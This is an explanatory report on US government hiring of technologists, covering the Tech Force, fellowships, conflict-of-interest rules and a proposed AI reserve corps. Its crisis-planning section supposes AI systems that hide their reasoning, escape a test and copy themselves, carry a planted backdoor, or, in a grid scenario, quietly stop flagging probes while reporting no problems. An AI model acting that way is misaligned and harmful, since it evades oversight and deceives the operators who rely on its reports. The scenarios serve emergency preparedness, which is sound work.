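The US government selected graduates for fellowships before Teach For America existed. President Jimmy Carter created the oldest scheme in 1977, and later presidents added others for technologists. In 2025 the Trump administration closed some of these schemes and dismissed people from others, while thousands of technology staff left the government. That December the administration launched the US Tech Force to recruit 1,000 technologists to work in federal agencies for two years.

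### The earlier schemes

The Presidential Management Fellows programme recruited people with advanced degrees in any subject. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, tested applicants and named the finalists, who then had to find an agency willing to hire them. After two years, the agency could keep fellows permanently without making them compete for the job again.

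OPM named 825 finalists in 2024. Over the programme's last ten years, an average of half the finalists never got a federal job, according to *US Tech Force*, an analysis by the law and AI research group LawAI. Agencies had to pay OPM $8,000 for each finalist they hired, which probably deterred some of them. Agencies also hired slowly, and finalists may have taken other jobs while they waited.

The Presidential Innovation Fellows are experienced technologists who usually advise an agency for a year. The programme began in 2012, and President Barack Obama made it permanent in 2015, according to FedScoop's *GSA announces a fresh cohort of Presidential Innovation Fellows* (2026).

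The Biden administration created the US Digital Corps in 2021 for technologists at the start of their careers. The Federation of American Scientists (2020) had proposed a corps whose members would get help with student loans and a faster route into ordinary federal jobs after two years. The Digital Corps was also meant to lead to permanent jobs. The General Services Administration (GSA) employed the fellows and lent them to other agencies after asking both sides for their preferences, so new fellows, unlike Management Fellows finalists, did not have to search for an employer. The 2024 class had 70 fellows.

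President Biden ordered the AI Talent Surge, a hiring drive, in an October 2023 executive order on AI. It brought in about 250 people in a year. Agencies could recruit through existing schemes such as the Digital Corps, so some of the 250 may also have been fellows. The White House said early recruits were helping to speed up permits, advising on AI investments and writing policy for the government's own use of AI.

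Figures on how many of these recruits stayed in government are much harder to find than figures on how many joined. A single retention rate would also mean little, because Innovation Fellows came for a year while Management Fellows could expect a career. We do know that half of the candidates chosen as Management Fellows never started.

### The dismissals and closures of 2025

President Trump ended the Management Fellows by executive order in February 2025, along with several other bodies he considered unnecessary. In March GSA closed 18F, its in-house team that helped agencies build and buy software. The US Digital Service became the US DOGE Service, after the Department of Government Efficiency, Elon Musk's drive to cut federal spending. The Digital Corps stopped taking new fellows. The administration also dismissed many recent hires and short-term staff, including some Innovation Fellows,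 according to a WIRED report cited by FedScoop.

Recent hires were the easiest people to remove. Most new federal employees serve a probationary period of one year, or two years in many jobs filled outside the ordinary competitive process. During that time an agency can dismiss them at short notice, and they have few grounds for appeal. An established employee can demand the evidence of poor performance or misconduct, answer it, and appeal to an independent board. Fixed-term staff have even less security, because an agency can let their appointments expire.

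Probation is meant to let managers dismiss new hires who perform badly, but in 2025 the administration used it to cut staff quickly. An engineer hired into an ordinary post through the AI Talent Surge in April 2024 would still have been on probation when the mass dismissals began in February 2025. Her agency could have removed her far more easily than a colleague who had maintained an obsolete system for 20 years. In September 2025 a federal judge in California ruled that OPM had unlawfully ordered the dismissals, but he did not require agencies to reinstate the workers.

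The administration wanted to spend less and employ fewer people. DOGE's first goal was to cut $2 trillion from the federal budget, according to Fortune (2026). Scott Kupor, the director of OPM, said the administration was building a leaner and more effective government. OPM had argued that probation continued the application process and gave nobody a right to a permanent job.

Some agency heads said they could manage with fewer people. Frank Bisignano, who runs the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), told a House committee that he was happy with his staff numbers. But the agency's inspector general reported that by the end of 2025 the IRS had hired only 50 of the roughly 2,200 people it expected to hire to process tax returns, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

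Dismissals were a small part of the losses. Fortune reported that 386,826 people left the federal workforce between January 2025 and January 2026, and that most resigned or retired. About 17,000 were formally laid off. Over the same period about 122,000 people joined, 55% fewer than in 2024.

By May 2026 the government had lost more than 16,500 IT workers since Trump took office, according to FedScoop's *Tech Force director says roughly 200 have been hired through the program* (2026). Nextgov/FCW's *GSA announces latest cohort of Presidential Innovation Fellows* (2026) gives almost 20,000 for 2025 alone, but that figure also includes data and telecommunications staff. Some of these workers would have retired or changed jobs under any president.

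Figures for people who worked on AI are scarcer. According to MeriTalk's *Experts Urge Faster Hiring and Stronger Support for Government Tech Talent*, GAO found that in 2025 one IRS research group lost 63 employees who worked on AI full or part time. The IRS was using AI for 126 purposes and planned more, but it had not worked out what skills it needed.

Technologists were an odd group to lose given the administration's own goals, because a government that wants to do the same work with fewer people needs someone to build better software. By the end of 2025 the administration was recruiting them again. James Walkinshaw, a Democratic congressman from Virginia, welcomed this but said in *Walkinshaw Statement on Trump Administration's Band-Aid Solution to Rebuild Federal Tech Talent* that a "handful of new hires" could not repair the damage.

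### What the Tech Force offers

OPM announced the Tech Force on 15 December 2025 and hoped to hire 1,000 people by the end of March, according to Federal News Network's *OPM seeks early-career talent for ‘Tech Force’ federal hiring initiative* (2025). LawAI describes a slower official timetable, with a small group starting in spring and the full 1,000 by September. Most recruits are software engineers, data specialists or project managers early in their careers. They serve for up to two years and can then apply for other government jobs.

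The pay is high for such junior staff. At the launch, OPM said salaries would range from about $130,000 to $195,000. By May 2026 the range was $150,000 to $200,000, compared with a starting salary of $86,000 in the Digital Corps, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Tech Force set out to hire 1,000 technologists last year* (2026). NIST planned to pay an average of $143,913 for most of the new technical posts it wanted at CAISI. A recent graduate updating a benefits system could therefore earn more than a specialist testing frontier models at CAISI.

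OPM achieved this mainly by hiring Tech Force recruits at GS-14, the second-highest of the fifteen ordinary grades, whereas Digital Corps fellows started at GS-9. Raising the grade requires no new pay law, but it puts beginners at the same grade as colleagues who took many years to reach it. One person familiar with the programme told Nextgov/FCW that the candidates lacked the usual experience of a GS-14 employee, and that nobody yet knew how the pay would affect morale in the teams they joined.

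OPM recruits and tests the candidates, but each agency has to hire and pay them. Salaries for 500 recruits would total between $75 million and $100 million a year, before benefits. Congress has given CAISI about $10 million a year, so it could not afford many Tech Force recruits. LawAI suggested that Congress provide money specifically for the Tech Force.

### From candidate to colleague

By mid-April OPM had sent agencies the names of more than 700 candidates who had passed its screening. At the end of May, about ten recruits were at work.

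| Date | Stage reached | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Goal for the first group | 1,000 |
| April 2026 | On OPM's lists of candidates | 717 |
| Late May 2026 | Hired | About 200 |
| Late May 2026 | At work | About 10 |
| June 2026 | At work | About 60 |
| November 2026 | At work | About 500 |

The lists are called shared certificates. One agency advertises a type of job and screens the applicants, and a 2016 law lets other agencies hire from its list without holding their own competitions. FedScoop's *OPM is floating hundreds of Tech Force candidates to agencies* describes three lists sent out by April, with 353 candidates for software engineering, 201 for data science and 163 who were mostly product managers.

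A software engineer can apply once and be considered by dozens of agencies, and a small agency does not have to write its own coding test. Candidates take a technical assessment run by an outside firm and then a technical interview, and OPM also reviews their résumés. Eric Sidle, the chief information officer at the Department of Housing and Urban Development, praised the screening and told FedScoop that he would hire 50 to 100 of the candidates if he could.

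But a manager can hire someone from the list only if there is a vacancy, money for the salary and time to conduct interviews. In June OPM was still urging agencies to look at its lists before advertising similar jobs. In *Current OPM Cross-Government Hiring Actions*, a memo to the heads of agencies, Kupor (2026) told them to set targets for interviews and offers. He listed what could delay a choice: the availability of interview panels, questions about job grading, confirmation of funding, the start of security checks and the capacity to bring in new staff.

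The memo listed 911 eligible Tech Force candidates, of whom 431 were software engineers, 271 project managers and 209 data analysts. All the jobs were at GS-14 in the Washington area. The location limits who will take them, because a graduate in Texas would have to move for a two-year appointment.

Recruits faced another delay between being hired and starting work. About 190 of the roughly 200 people hired by late May had not started. Sam Corcos, the Treasury's chief information officer, posted in April that he had "already recruited over 100 people" from the Tech Force. If his count was right, nearly all of them must still have been waiting in late May.

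Ordinary federal procedure caused part of this delay. Sidle's department had only just reached the background checks for its recruits in late May, after changing how it hired. Human resources offices had other work, and some were confused about which rules applied. For example, agencies normally have to give priority to qualified federal employees who have been laid off. Kupor told Nextgov/FCW that this rule did not apply to the Tech Force because of the legal authority it used. Technologists who had lost their federal jobs in 2025 therefore got no priority for Tech Force jobs.

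That authority, called Schedule A, lets agencies hire outside the ordinary competition, which takes about 100 days on average. It does not speed up vetting. LawAI estimates that a security clearance takes from two to more than six months for most new staff, although agencies have sometimes cleared political appointees in days. LawAI recommended interim clearances, which let someone start work before their investigation is finished if it has raised no early concerns. Agencies can already grant these but do so unevenly.

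### Veterans' preference

Schedule A did not remove veterans' preference either, which gives people who have served in the armed forces an advantage when they apply for federal jobs. Pete Waterman runs FedRAMP, the GSA programme that sets security standards for the cloud services agencies buy. He complained on LinkedIn in July that his team could not consider other Tech Force candidates until every veteran had received an offer, according to Nextgov/FCW's *GSA official says veterans' preference in federal hiring is hampering tech recruiting* (2026).

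Suppose FedRAMP has three vacancies and the list of engineers includes ten veterans. If Waterman described the rule correctly, he could fill all three posts before seeing a non-veteran, and might miss the one applicant who had spent years securing cloud services.

However, the veterans on OPM's lists have passed the same technical tests as everyone else, so the rule does not force a manager to hire someone who can't code. The rule also deliberately rewards military service, and Congress could exempt technical jobs from it. But a test score is a rough measure of a specialist, and the smaller the field, the more a manager loses by ignoring everything else. CAISI avoids the problem by using direct-hire authority for its evaluators.

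GSA put Waterman on administrative leave over the post, MeriTalk reported, and he returned several weeks later, on 27 August. Other managers with the same difficulty have a reason to keep quiet, so his complaint may be the best public account of a more common problem.

### Halfway to the goal

Kevin Hennecken, the Tech Force's director, said in May that he expected more than 100 people to be at work in June and 300 to 500 by the end of summer. The actual number in June was about 60. In November Kupor said that almost 500 engineers were working for agencies and that the programme was "going really well" (Alder, 2026, *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers*).

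That is a large increase, averaging almost 90 people a month over five months. At the same rate, the Tech Force would reach 1,000 in spring 2027, about a year later than OPM first hoped. But 500 people is more than seven times the size of the Digital Corps' last class and twice the number the AI Talent Surge hired in its first year. The Tech Force was late mainly because its first deadline was unrealistic. OPM had allowed three and a half months to advertise the jobs and to test, choose, vet and bring in 1,000 people.

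The Tech Force compares less well with the Management Fellows. If the 911 candidates listed in June were the only ones, agencies had taken about 55% of them by November, close to the Management Fellows' 50%. OPM has probably added candidates since June, including some for cybersecurity jobs, so the real share may be lower. But the Tech Force's lists are still open, so agencies may hire more people from them.

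Five hundred recruits also equal only about 3% of the 16,500 IT staff the government lost. A good engineer with modern tools may replace several people who maintained old systems. But the recruits know less about those systems than the people who left, and an agency's payment software may depend on decisions that only those people could explain.

### Overseeing AI or spreading it

Few of these recruits seem to oversee AI companies or test their models. OPM's figures divide the recruits by occupation, so there is no exact count, but the projects it advertised are a good guide. LawAI lists these as AI implementation, application development, data modernisation and the delivery of digital services, with no mention of AI evaluation. The first recruit joined OPM, where Kupor planned to use data science to find fraud in federal employees' health insurance. Sidle wanted his recruits to modernise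 systems across the housing department.

Some recruits will do work close to oversight. In April OPM added cybersecurity jobs because agencies asked for them, and Trump's June executive order on AI security required the Tech Force to expand this recruitment within 60 days. Someone who can investigate a hack of a government department could also help investigate one carried out by an AI agent. Other recruits will have to decide whether an AI tool is accurate enough for a tax office to use. That work protects taxpayers, but the government learns nothing from it about what a criminal could do with an unreleased model.

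The Innovation Fellows' placements are a little closer to AI oversight. Of the 17 fellows named in 2026, two went to NIST, CAISI's parent institute, and three to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The announcement did not say that either NIST fellow would work for CAISI. The others have posts on subjects such as passports, fisheries and bridges. GSA (2026) described the whole class as working on the administration's priorities.

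OPM could change the balance by assigning a small share of Tech Force recruits to CAISI. NIST sought 34 new posts for CAISI, equal to about 7% of the 500 recruits already at work. LawAI argued that evaluation fits the Tech Force's purpose and might attract better applicants, because people can rarely get experience of national security work on AI outside government. But CAISI would need money for the salaries. The Tech Force also selects for general engineering skill, so many recruits would need further training.

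### Partner companies and deferred pay

OpenAI, xAI, Palantir, Google, Nvidia and several dozen other companies support the Tech Force. They offer training and mentors, nominate some of their employees for temporary government jobs, and promise to consider hiring former recruits. OPM added nine more companies in June, including Cisco and Scale AI, as FedScoop's *Cisco, Scale AI among new batch of Tech Force partners* reported.

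The companies' involvement makes the scheme more attractive to graduates who fear that two years in government will hurt their careers. A promise from Nvidia to consider them for jobs afterwards costs the government nothing and comes from an employer whose opinion they care about. It works much like the job deferrals that helped Teach For America recruit.

The companies also stand to gain, because they sell software and AI to the agencies where the recruits will work, and the recruits' main task is to help those agencies adopt it. The founder of Moveworks, one of the new partners, said his own kind of product "belongs inside government". A recruit trained on OpenAI's tools may choose them later without meaning to favour the company. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Partners With AI Firms to Build Tech Talent Pipeline* (2025) noted that some partners, including Palantir and Musk's xAI, had been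 friendly with Trump.

The most serious conflicts concern the experienced managers the Tech Force borrows from its partner companies to lead its young engineers. They take unpaid leave and temporarily become federal employees, so the government's conflict-of-interest rules apply to them. These rules bar officials from taking outside pay for government work or taking part in decisions that would affect their own finances.

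The Tech Force lets managers borrowed from companies keep shares they have been promised but do not yet own. The Justice Department approved this in March 2026, though the arrangement made ethics experts nervous, according to Nextgov/FCW. Keeping the shares removes one of the biggest costs of taking a government job mid-career.

There is a fair case for letting managers keep their shares. The company promised the shares before the manager joined the government, and few people would give up several years of pay for a two-year post. But a manager who is due to receive $500,000 of Nvidia shares will gain if Nvidia does well, and she expects to return to the company. She can stay out of a decision to buy its chips, though it is harder to avoid working on a general plan to expand AI across a department, which could benefit Nvidia without naming it.

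Staying out of decisions also works badly in a small team. If the manager withdraws from choosing an AI supplier, her junior engineers have to choose without her, knowing which company she will go back to. Ethics offices have to judge such cases individually, and LawAI warned that the answers could change as projects and share prices change.

These arrangements have affected few people so far. In late May the first manager was about to start at OPM, and more than 15 others were waiting for a suitable agency. The risk would be much greater in a body that tests or regulates the partner companies. The White House removed Collin Burns from CAISI over his past job at Anthropic. A manager on leave from OpenAI would have a stronger tie to her company than Burns had to Anthropic and should not be judging its models.

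### Two years or a career

OPM does not expect most Tech Force recruits to stay. Kupor wants people to move between government and business throughout their careers, and told reporters that both sides benefit. Arun Gupta, who runs NobleReach, a nonprofit that places young technologists in public service, made a similar argument at a conference in November. He said agencies should offer young people a hard problem to work on now instead of asking them to commit for several decades.

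A two-year offer probably attracts people who would never apply for a permanent government job. It also suits a field in which technical knowledge becomes outdated quickly, because an engineer who joins in 2028 will know how companies' methods of building AI systems have changed since her predecessor joined in 2026.

The case for government careers is that knowledge of government takes longer to acquire and companies don't teach it. Somebody has to remember why the last attempt to replace a system failed, which official can approve an exception, and what a company promised two years ago. The Tech Force often puts its recruits in separate teams, so they may have few chances to teach permanent staff what they know. When a team leaves, the agency may have software that nobody there can maintain.

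Walkinshaw introduced a bill in November to give federal technology fellows a faster path to permanent jobs. Newhouse (2026) reports in *Federal tech fellows would get an expedited path to permanent jobs* that he wanted to "open the door" to longer service. The bill will lapse if it does not pass before the new Congress meets in January, but Walkinshaw's party will then control both houses and he could reintroduce it.

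LawAI had proposed a way to do this without Congress. The president can grant people who complete a programme "non-competitive eligibility", which lets an agency hire them for an ordinary post without considering outside applicants. Former Peace Corps volunteers already have it. LawAI favoured making the eligibility last three years, so that a recruit who left for a company and missed government work could return quickly.

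An easier route would help those who want to stay, but they would also need a job worth having. OPM's high starting pay fills the Tech Force but makes the next government job look worse, because most ordinary posts for a 25-year-old pay far less than GS-14. If an agency offered a recruit a lower grade at the end of her two years, she could lose tens of thousands of dollars a year by staying, while a partner company might offer her a raise.

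Recruits may also be discouraged because Innovation Fellows lost their jobs in 2025, which gives them reason to doubt that a government career is secure. A recruit who moves to a permanent post could face a new probationary period, in which she would be as easy to dismiss as the specialists hired in 2024. Congress could deal with this by counting her two years in the Tech Force towards probation.

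Jennifer Anastasoff runs the Tech Talent Project, a nonprofit that helps governments recruit technologists. She thinks the argument about pay and careers can distract from a simpler problem, which is slow hiring. About 11,000 technologists have told her organisation that they are interested in government work, and at the November conference she asked public managers whether they could hire one of them within two months. About ten people started work through the Tech Force in its first five months.

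## Outside experts on loan to government

A government that cannot fill a post quickly can sometimes borrow an expert who stays on another organisation's payroll, so the agency does not have to create a job. American fellowships have brought scientists into government this way for half a century, usually for about a year. More recently, two think tanks have proposed reserves of AI experts who would keep their ordinary jobs and work for the government for short periods.

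### Borrowing under a 1970 law

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets federal agencies borrow staff from universities, nonprofits and research centres that the government funds but does not run. *Building AI Surge Capacity* (2025), a study by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, on how to bring in AI experts quickly, describes the procedure. An agency finds someone who has worked for their employer for at least 90 days. It checks that the employer is eligible, unless another agency has already done so. The agency and the employer then agree on the person's duties and on who pays.

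The agency can pay all, part or none of the expert's salary, and a charity can give the lending organisation money to cover it. A loan lasts up to two years and can be extended by another two. The borrowed expert may lead a project but may not supervise federal employees. Arranging a loan is simpler than ordinary competitive hiring, but it usually takes three to six months, and sometimes a year.

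Companies cannot lend staff under the act, which rules out most of the people who build frontier models. The act also excludes independent researchers because they have no employer to lend them. The Defense Department has had a separate staff exchange with companies since 2017, and both think tanks want a similar one for AI experts across the government.

### Fellowships paid for from outside

The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) began placing scientists in Congress as fellows in 1973 and later added federal agencies. Applicants normally need a doctorate, though engineers can apply with a master's degree and some experience. Other scientific societies choose and pay many of the fellows in Congress, while agencies generally pay for the fellows they host. The programme grew from seven fellows in its first year to more than 200 a year by the 2010s.

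TechCongress, a nonprofit, began in 2016 with two fellows. It recruits technologists, pays them with foundation money, and helps them find positions with a member of Congress or a committee.

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, founded in 2022, focuses on AI, biotechnology and other new technologies. It looks for expertise in one of these subjects but does not require policy experience, according to its *2026 Horizon Fellowship*. Horizon trains fellows and helps them find a host in a federal agency, Congress or a think tank. Its first fellows served for one or two years, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I*, but placements in the 2026 scheme last six to 12 months.

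The Horizon Institute for Public Service advertises a placement rate of 100%, whereas half of the finalists in the old Presidential Management Fellows programme never got a federal job. The difference is not very surprising, since Horizon has far fewer people to place and an office has little reason to refuse an expert it doesn't have to pay for.

Figures on Horizon's size and results are less reliable. *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an entry on Longterm Wiki, a reference site that compiles information from other sources, gives a cohort of 27 and a stipend of $113,000. It also reports that Horizon has placed more than 150 people in three years and that over 90% moved into full-time policy or government jobs. Three cohorts of 27 would total only 81, so the larger figure may include other programmes. The 90% also includes policy jobs that could be at think tanks, so the share who stayed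 in government is probably lower.

### The dispute over Horizon

In October 2023 Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, an investigation of who paid Horizon's fellows. Most of the money came from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker financed mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for the first group of fellows. It has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving and is the main funder of Transformer.

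The fellows were close to the people writing AI law. The three senators leading the Senate's work on AI with Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Another fellow had come straight from OpenAI to the office of Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing to require companies to get a licence to develop advanced AI.

Critics objected to this for several reasons, some better supported than others. One concern was financial ties to AI companies, since Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017 and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, argued that licensing would protect a few companies from competitors because only they could meet the conditions. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said that the AI industry was in effect putting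 its own staff into Congress.

This charge holds only if the donor wants his investment to grow, the fellows favour what he favours, the senators follow the fellows' advice, and the resulting law helps Anthropic. Moskovitz promised to put any return from Anthropic into his charitable work. Open Philanthropy argued that rules for frontier models would burden large companies and spare small ones. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, had publicly opposed licensing that June because it looked like "picking winners". These facts don't rule out a conflict of interest, but they make financial gain a weak explanation for the fellowships.

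The concern about the donor's opinions is stronger. Open Philanthropy wanted Washington to pay more attention to catastrophic risks from future AI. Raji and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, feared that Congress would neglect existing harms, such as biased systems and loss of privacy. Congress has few technical staff and little time, so a donor who supplies free experts on one kind of risk can influence which risks Congress discusses, even if every fellow gives honest advice.

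Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's executive director, replied that the fellowship did not pursue particular policies, screen applicants for their beliefs about AI risk, or send fellows to offices it had chosen. He said Horizon now operated independently of Open Philanthropy but did not say how much of its money still came from there. Politico also found an August 2022 Open Philanthropy document inviting candidates who shared Open Philanthropy's interest in catastrophic risks. The same document promised "ideological diversity" and said applicants need not hold any particular worldview. It suggests that the founders at first hoped to attract people with similar concerns, but not that they rejected everyone else.

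The senators' offices mostly answered that elected members made the decisions. Martin Heinrich's office said his fellow always worked under senior staff. This supervision offers some protection, but a senior aide who doesn't understand AI may struggle to notice what a fellow's briefing leaves out.

The dispute did not end the programme. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* later revived the dispute, but repeated Stretton's objection from 2023. Congress has not passed the licensing law that critics feared. AI agents have broken into real organisations, so at least some of the dangers that Venkatasubramanian called "speculative science fiction" now look less remote. That does not settle whether a donor should pay the people who advise Congress about those dangers.

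### What the conflict rules cover

A fellow borrowed by a federal agency generally has to follow the same ethics rules as its employees. She may not work on matters that affect her own finances or those of her outside employer. After she leaves, she may not represent others before the government on a specific case she worked on.

These rules are mainly about money. They do not stop a fellow from working on a subject about which her employer's donors have strong opinions, if the employer is a nonprofit with nothing to gain financially. Stretton wanted a wider rule that would keep congressional fellows away from any issue in which their funder had a policy interest. Applied strictly, that rule would stop a chemist paid by a chemistry society from advising on research budgets, and would leave many fellows with nothing useful to do.

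The US Senate requires offices to report anyone who works there for more than four weeks while paid by an outside source. Under House ethics guidance, offices should not give fellows duties that would benefit the organisation sponsoring them. This rule works better when the benefit would be a contract or subsidy than when it would be support for a donor's political cause.

David Skaggs, a former chair of the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, asked for full disclosure of where fellows come from. Horizon already published their names and placements. With little effort, it could also publish each donor's share of its income, so that a senator could consider that funding when judging a fellow's advice.

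### Meta's money in Britain

In January 2026 the British government announced a group of AI fellows backed by $1 million from Meta. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, runs the scheme. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Top British AI expertise to help spark renewal of public services* names four of the fellows, three of them university researchers and the fourth a data scientist at the Turing Institute. They have a year to build open-source tools, including one that analyses images to help councils decide which transport repairs to do first. Other tools are for defence and national security teams and will run offline or on secure networks.

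If Open Philanthropy's money is suspect because the donor cares about the result, Meta's is at least as suspect. Meta develops AI models and sells advertising that governments regulate, so it has an interest in how officials see it. Its profits also depend on government decisions more directly than a charity's grants do.

The risk is smaller with these fellows because a tool that finds cracks in a road has little influence on AI law, whereas Horizon's fellows were helping to write it. The Turing Institute is also an intermediary between Meta and the fellows, as Horizon was between Open Philanthropy and Congress. But Meta releases some of its models for anyone to use, so it could benefit if the fellows build open-source tools on them and departments come to rely on those tools. The announcement did not specify which models the fellows would use, who chose the projects or what conflict rules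 applied.

AISI is part of the department that accepted Meta's money. There is no sign that the gift affected AISI's work, and $1 million is small compared with AISI's £66 million a year. It would be sensible for both countries to keep fellows funded by a donor away from regulating or buying that donor's products, and to publish the funding agreement.

### A reserve for emergencies

A year-long fellowship is little help when a crisis begins on a Tuesday. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy proposed a National AI Reserve Corps of experts who would have security clearance in advance and keep their ordinary jobs until the government called them. It based the case on seven imagined crises that it thought plausible within two to five years:

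- a public model works out secret facts about American spy satellites from open sources
- a military warning system raises false alarms and hides its reasoning
- a foreign state activates a hidden weakness in an AI system that protects infrastructure
- an AI agent built for espionage escapes during a test and copies itself
- hackers steal and publish a model that can help design biological weapons
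- a criminal tricks a commercial model into helping to make a new pathogen
- a drug company's agent designs a poison and tries to get it into a reservoir

The researchers collected ideas for possible crises from AI security specialists and refined them with expert reviewers, but did not estimate how likely each one was. The list is useful mainly because it shows how varied the work could be. An expert who can trace a stolen model may know nothing about power grids, and the government cannot know beforehand which kind of expert it will need.

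Ordinary hiring is too slow for any of these. Even the routes that skip open competition usually take three to six months. A Secret clearance also typically takes several months. Top Secret clearance with access to "sensitive compartmented information", which includes much intelligence material, takes at least six months and often a year or more. Investigators interview the applicant's relatives, friends, neighbours and past employers. Agencies also treat past drug use differently, and some are slow to accept a clearance that another agency has granted. People who are not American citizens cannot get a clearance.

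A new recruit then needs a pass, a computer and training, which normally take a few more weeks. The hiring staff may be overworked, or unable to tell a good model evaluator from a bad one.

The reserve would do most of this before the crisis. The government could use several existing legal routes, each with a different drawback:

| Route | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Loan under the 1970 act | The lender can keep paying the salary | Companies cannot take part |
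| Expert or consultant appointment | Open to company staff, who can work unpaid and keep their salaries | They may not do the regular staff's work |
| Schedule A for a critical hiring need | Could take days or a couple of weeks | Ends after 60 days at most in any 12 months |
| Contract agreed in advance | Work can start within weeks of an order | Officials must still make the decisions |

Reservists would also be "special government employees", a legal status for people expected to work no more than 130 days in a year. This status relaxes some conflict-of-interest rules and lets their companies keep paying them on days when they work for the government. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy preferred a new law to this patchwork. OPM could create a single hiring route under Schedule A without Congress, but higher pay would require an act of Congress.

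The reserve would hold joint exercises, perhaps twice a year and possibly alongside AI conferences that many members would attend anyway. Former officials had warned that civilian reserves tend to fail at coordination. Experts who have never worked together may not know who is in charge or what they are allowed to do.

The researchers did not choose which part of government should run the reserve. The White House has prestige but little capacity to run operations, and NIST has CAISI's expertise but little experience of emergencies. The Department of Homeland Security has that experience, but several researchers at frontier AI companies said they would be less willing to work for it.

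In *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (2026), Salvador, Crovitz and Mahmood made a similar proposal for a different purpose. They work at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump. Their Tech Force Reserve would extend the US Tech Force to people who do not want to leave private-sector jobs, using the same 130-day status. They suggested that Congress authorise $100 million, ten times CAISI's yearly appropriation, to cover pay and security clearances for a pilot at the Pentagon.

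Members of the Tech Force Reserve are meant to work part-time, mainly helping the Pentagon adopt AI, whether or not there is a disaster. This would give them more practice at government work than people who meet twice a year for an exercise. But someone who spends 130 days a year modernising Pentagon software may not be prepared to investigate a rogue AI agent, and might be busy with another project when one appears.

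### One crisis by the day

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy worked out two scenarios in detail, one of which involves a hidden weakness in an infrastructure system. Several operators of the American power grid use a frontier model to watch for cyberattacks. Small, unexplained changes in the flow of electricity become more frequent, but the model keeps reporting no problems. It has also stopped flagging a type of probe it used to catch. A week earlier, a hostile state had invaded an American ally. The model may be helping the attackers if the operators leave it running, but turning it off would remove their best way to detect an attack.

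The government wants an engineer from an AI company to examine the model. She is an American citizen who has never had a security clearance, and she needs to read intelligence about the hostile state. Suppose an agency takes a week to find her and two more weeks to appoint her under Schedule A, and a Secret clearance takes three months.

| Day | Under present rules | With a reserve |
|---|---|---|
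| 0 | Officials begin looking for an expert | Officials call her |
| 1 | Search continues | Her employer releases her and lawyers check for conflicts |
| 2 | Search continues | She reads the first classified report |
| 7 | She applies for clearance | She is at work |
| 21 | She starts, perhaps with an interim clearance | She is at work |
| 81 | Her 60-day appointment ends | She can stay until she has worked 130 days |
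| About 97 | She could have a Secret clearance | – |
| About 190 | She could have the Top Secret access she needs | – |

Under present rules, she could therefore see classified material on about day 21 at the earliest, compared with day 2 in the reserve. Day 21 depends on an interim clearance. The Defense Department has begun to issue these in days or weeks, but some agencies limit them so much that the holder can do little. Without one, she would wait until at least day 97. By then the quickest hiring route would have expired, and the agency would have to reappoint her by another route.

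These are estimates, and an agency that urgently needed one person could probably move faster. It could also start with people who already have clearance, such as staff at the research centres it funds, or reassign contractors from other work. The engineer could start on the parts of the problem that are not secret. A reserve would help most if the right expert had never worked for the government and the important evidence was classified.

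With a reserve, the clearance investigation takes just as long but happens before anyone needs the result. A first Top Secret clearance costs an agency at least $5,000, so clearing 200 people would cost at least $1 million, which is little compared with the cost of a long power cut.

A reserve also cannot respond to an incident that nobody has reported. In the Medicare case, 84 of the 93 days passed before OpenAI told the Australian government anything, so even reservists who could start on day 2 of a response could not have helped during that time.

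### Whom the reservists work for

A reservist on her company's payroll may be investigating a failure that affects the company's reputation, share price and legal liability. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy accepted that divided loyalty was a real danger but thought it was smaller in short emergency work. Reservists would mostly solve technical problems and leave after days or weeks, and agencies could keep some information and decisions from them. If Congress let companies lend staff under the 1970 act, it could also require agencies to report each use and bar the borrowed staff from writing rules.

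Technical work is harder to separate from policy in a crisis. One of the first technical questions is whose system failed, and the answer may determine who pays for the damage. An engineer on loan could protect her employer without lying, for example by examining other explanations first.

Another problem is that the law would keep her out of some of these cases. Suppose a reserve has 60 members, 15 from each of three leading AI companies and 15 from universities and nonprofits. If one company's model causes the crisis, its 15 employees would normally have to withdraw, although they know the model best. Lawyers would then have to decide whether the other 30 company employees stand to gain from a rival's trouble. If they do, only the 15 members from universities and nonprofits are left. Agencies can sometimes grant waivers, but an administration that removed a CAISI director over his past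 job at Anthropic might hesitate to grant them to Anthropic's current staff.

Contractors mostly avoid the personal conflict-of-interest rules, which the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy counted as an advantage of contracts. This does make contracts faster, but an engineer's loyalties are the same whether the government hires her directly or pays her company, so agencies should at least ask contractors for the same financial disclosures they ask of employees.

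The government would also depend on the companies to release their people. An employer can end a loan under the 1970 act at any time, and a company under attack will want to keep its best security staff. If the attack affects several AI companies at once, they will all want to keep theirs. A reserve with more members from universities, nonprofits and government-funded research centres would be more dependable, though it would have less recent experience of the newest models. But one expert told the researchers that even in ordinary times, academics can struggle to get leave for government service.

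Cost is the best argument for accepting these risks. At the $169,279 that NIST planned to pay CAISI's more senior technical recruits, 200 full-time specialists would cost about $34 million a year in salaries. Paying 200 reservists at the same rate for 30 working days each would cost about $4 million. But the full-time specialists would also do useful work during the rest of the year, such as testing models before anything went wrong.

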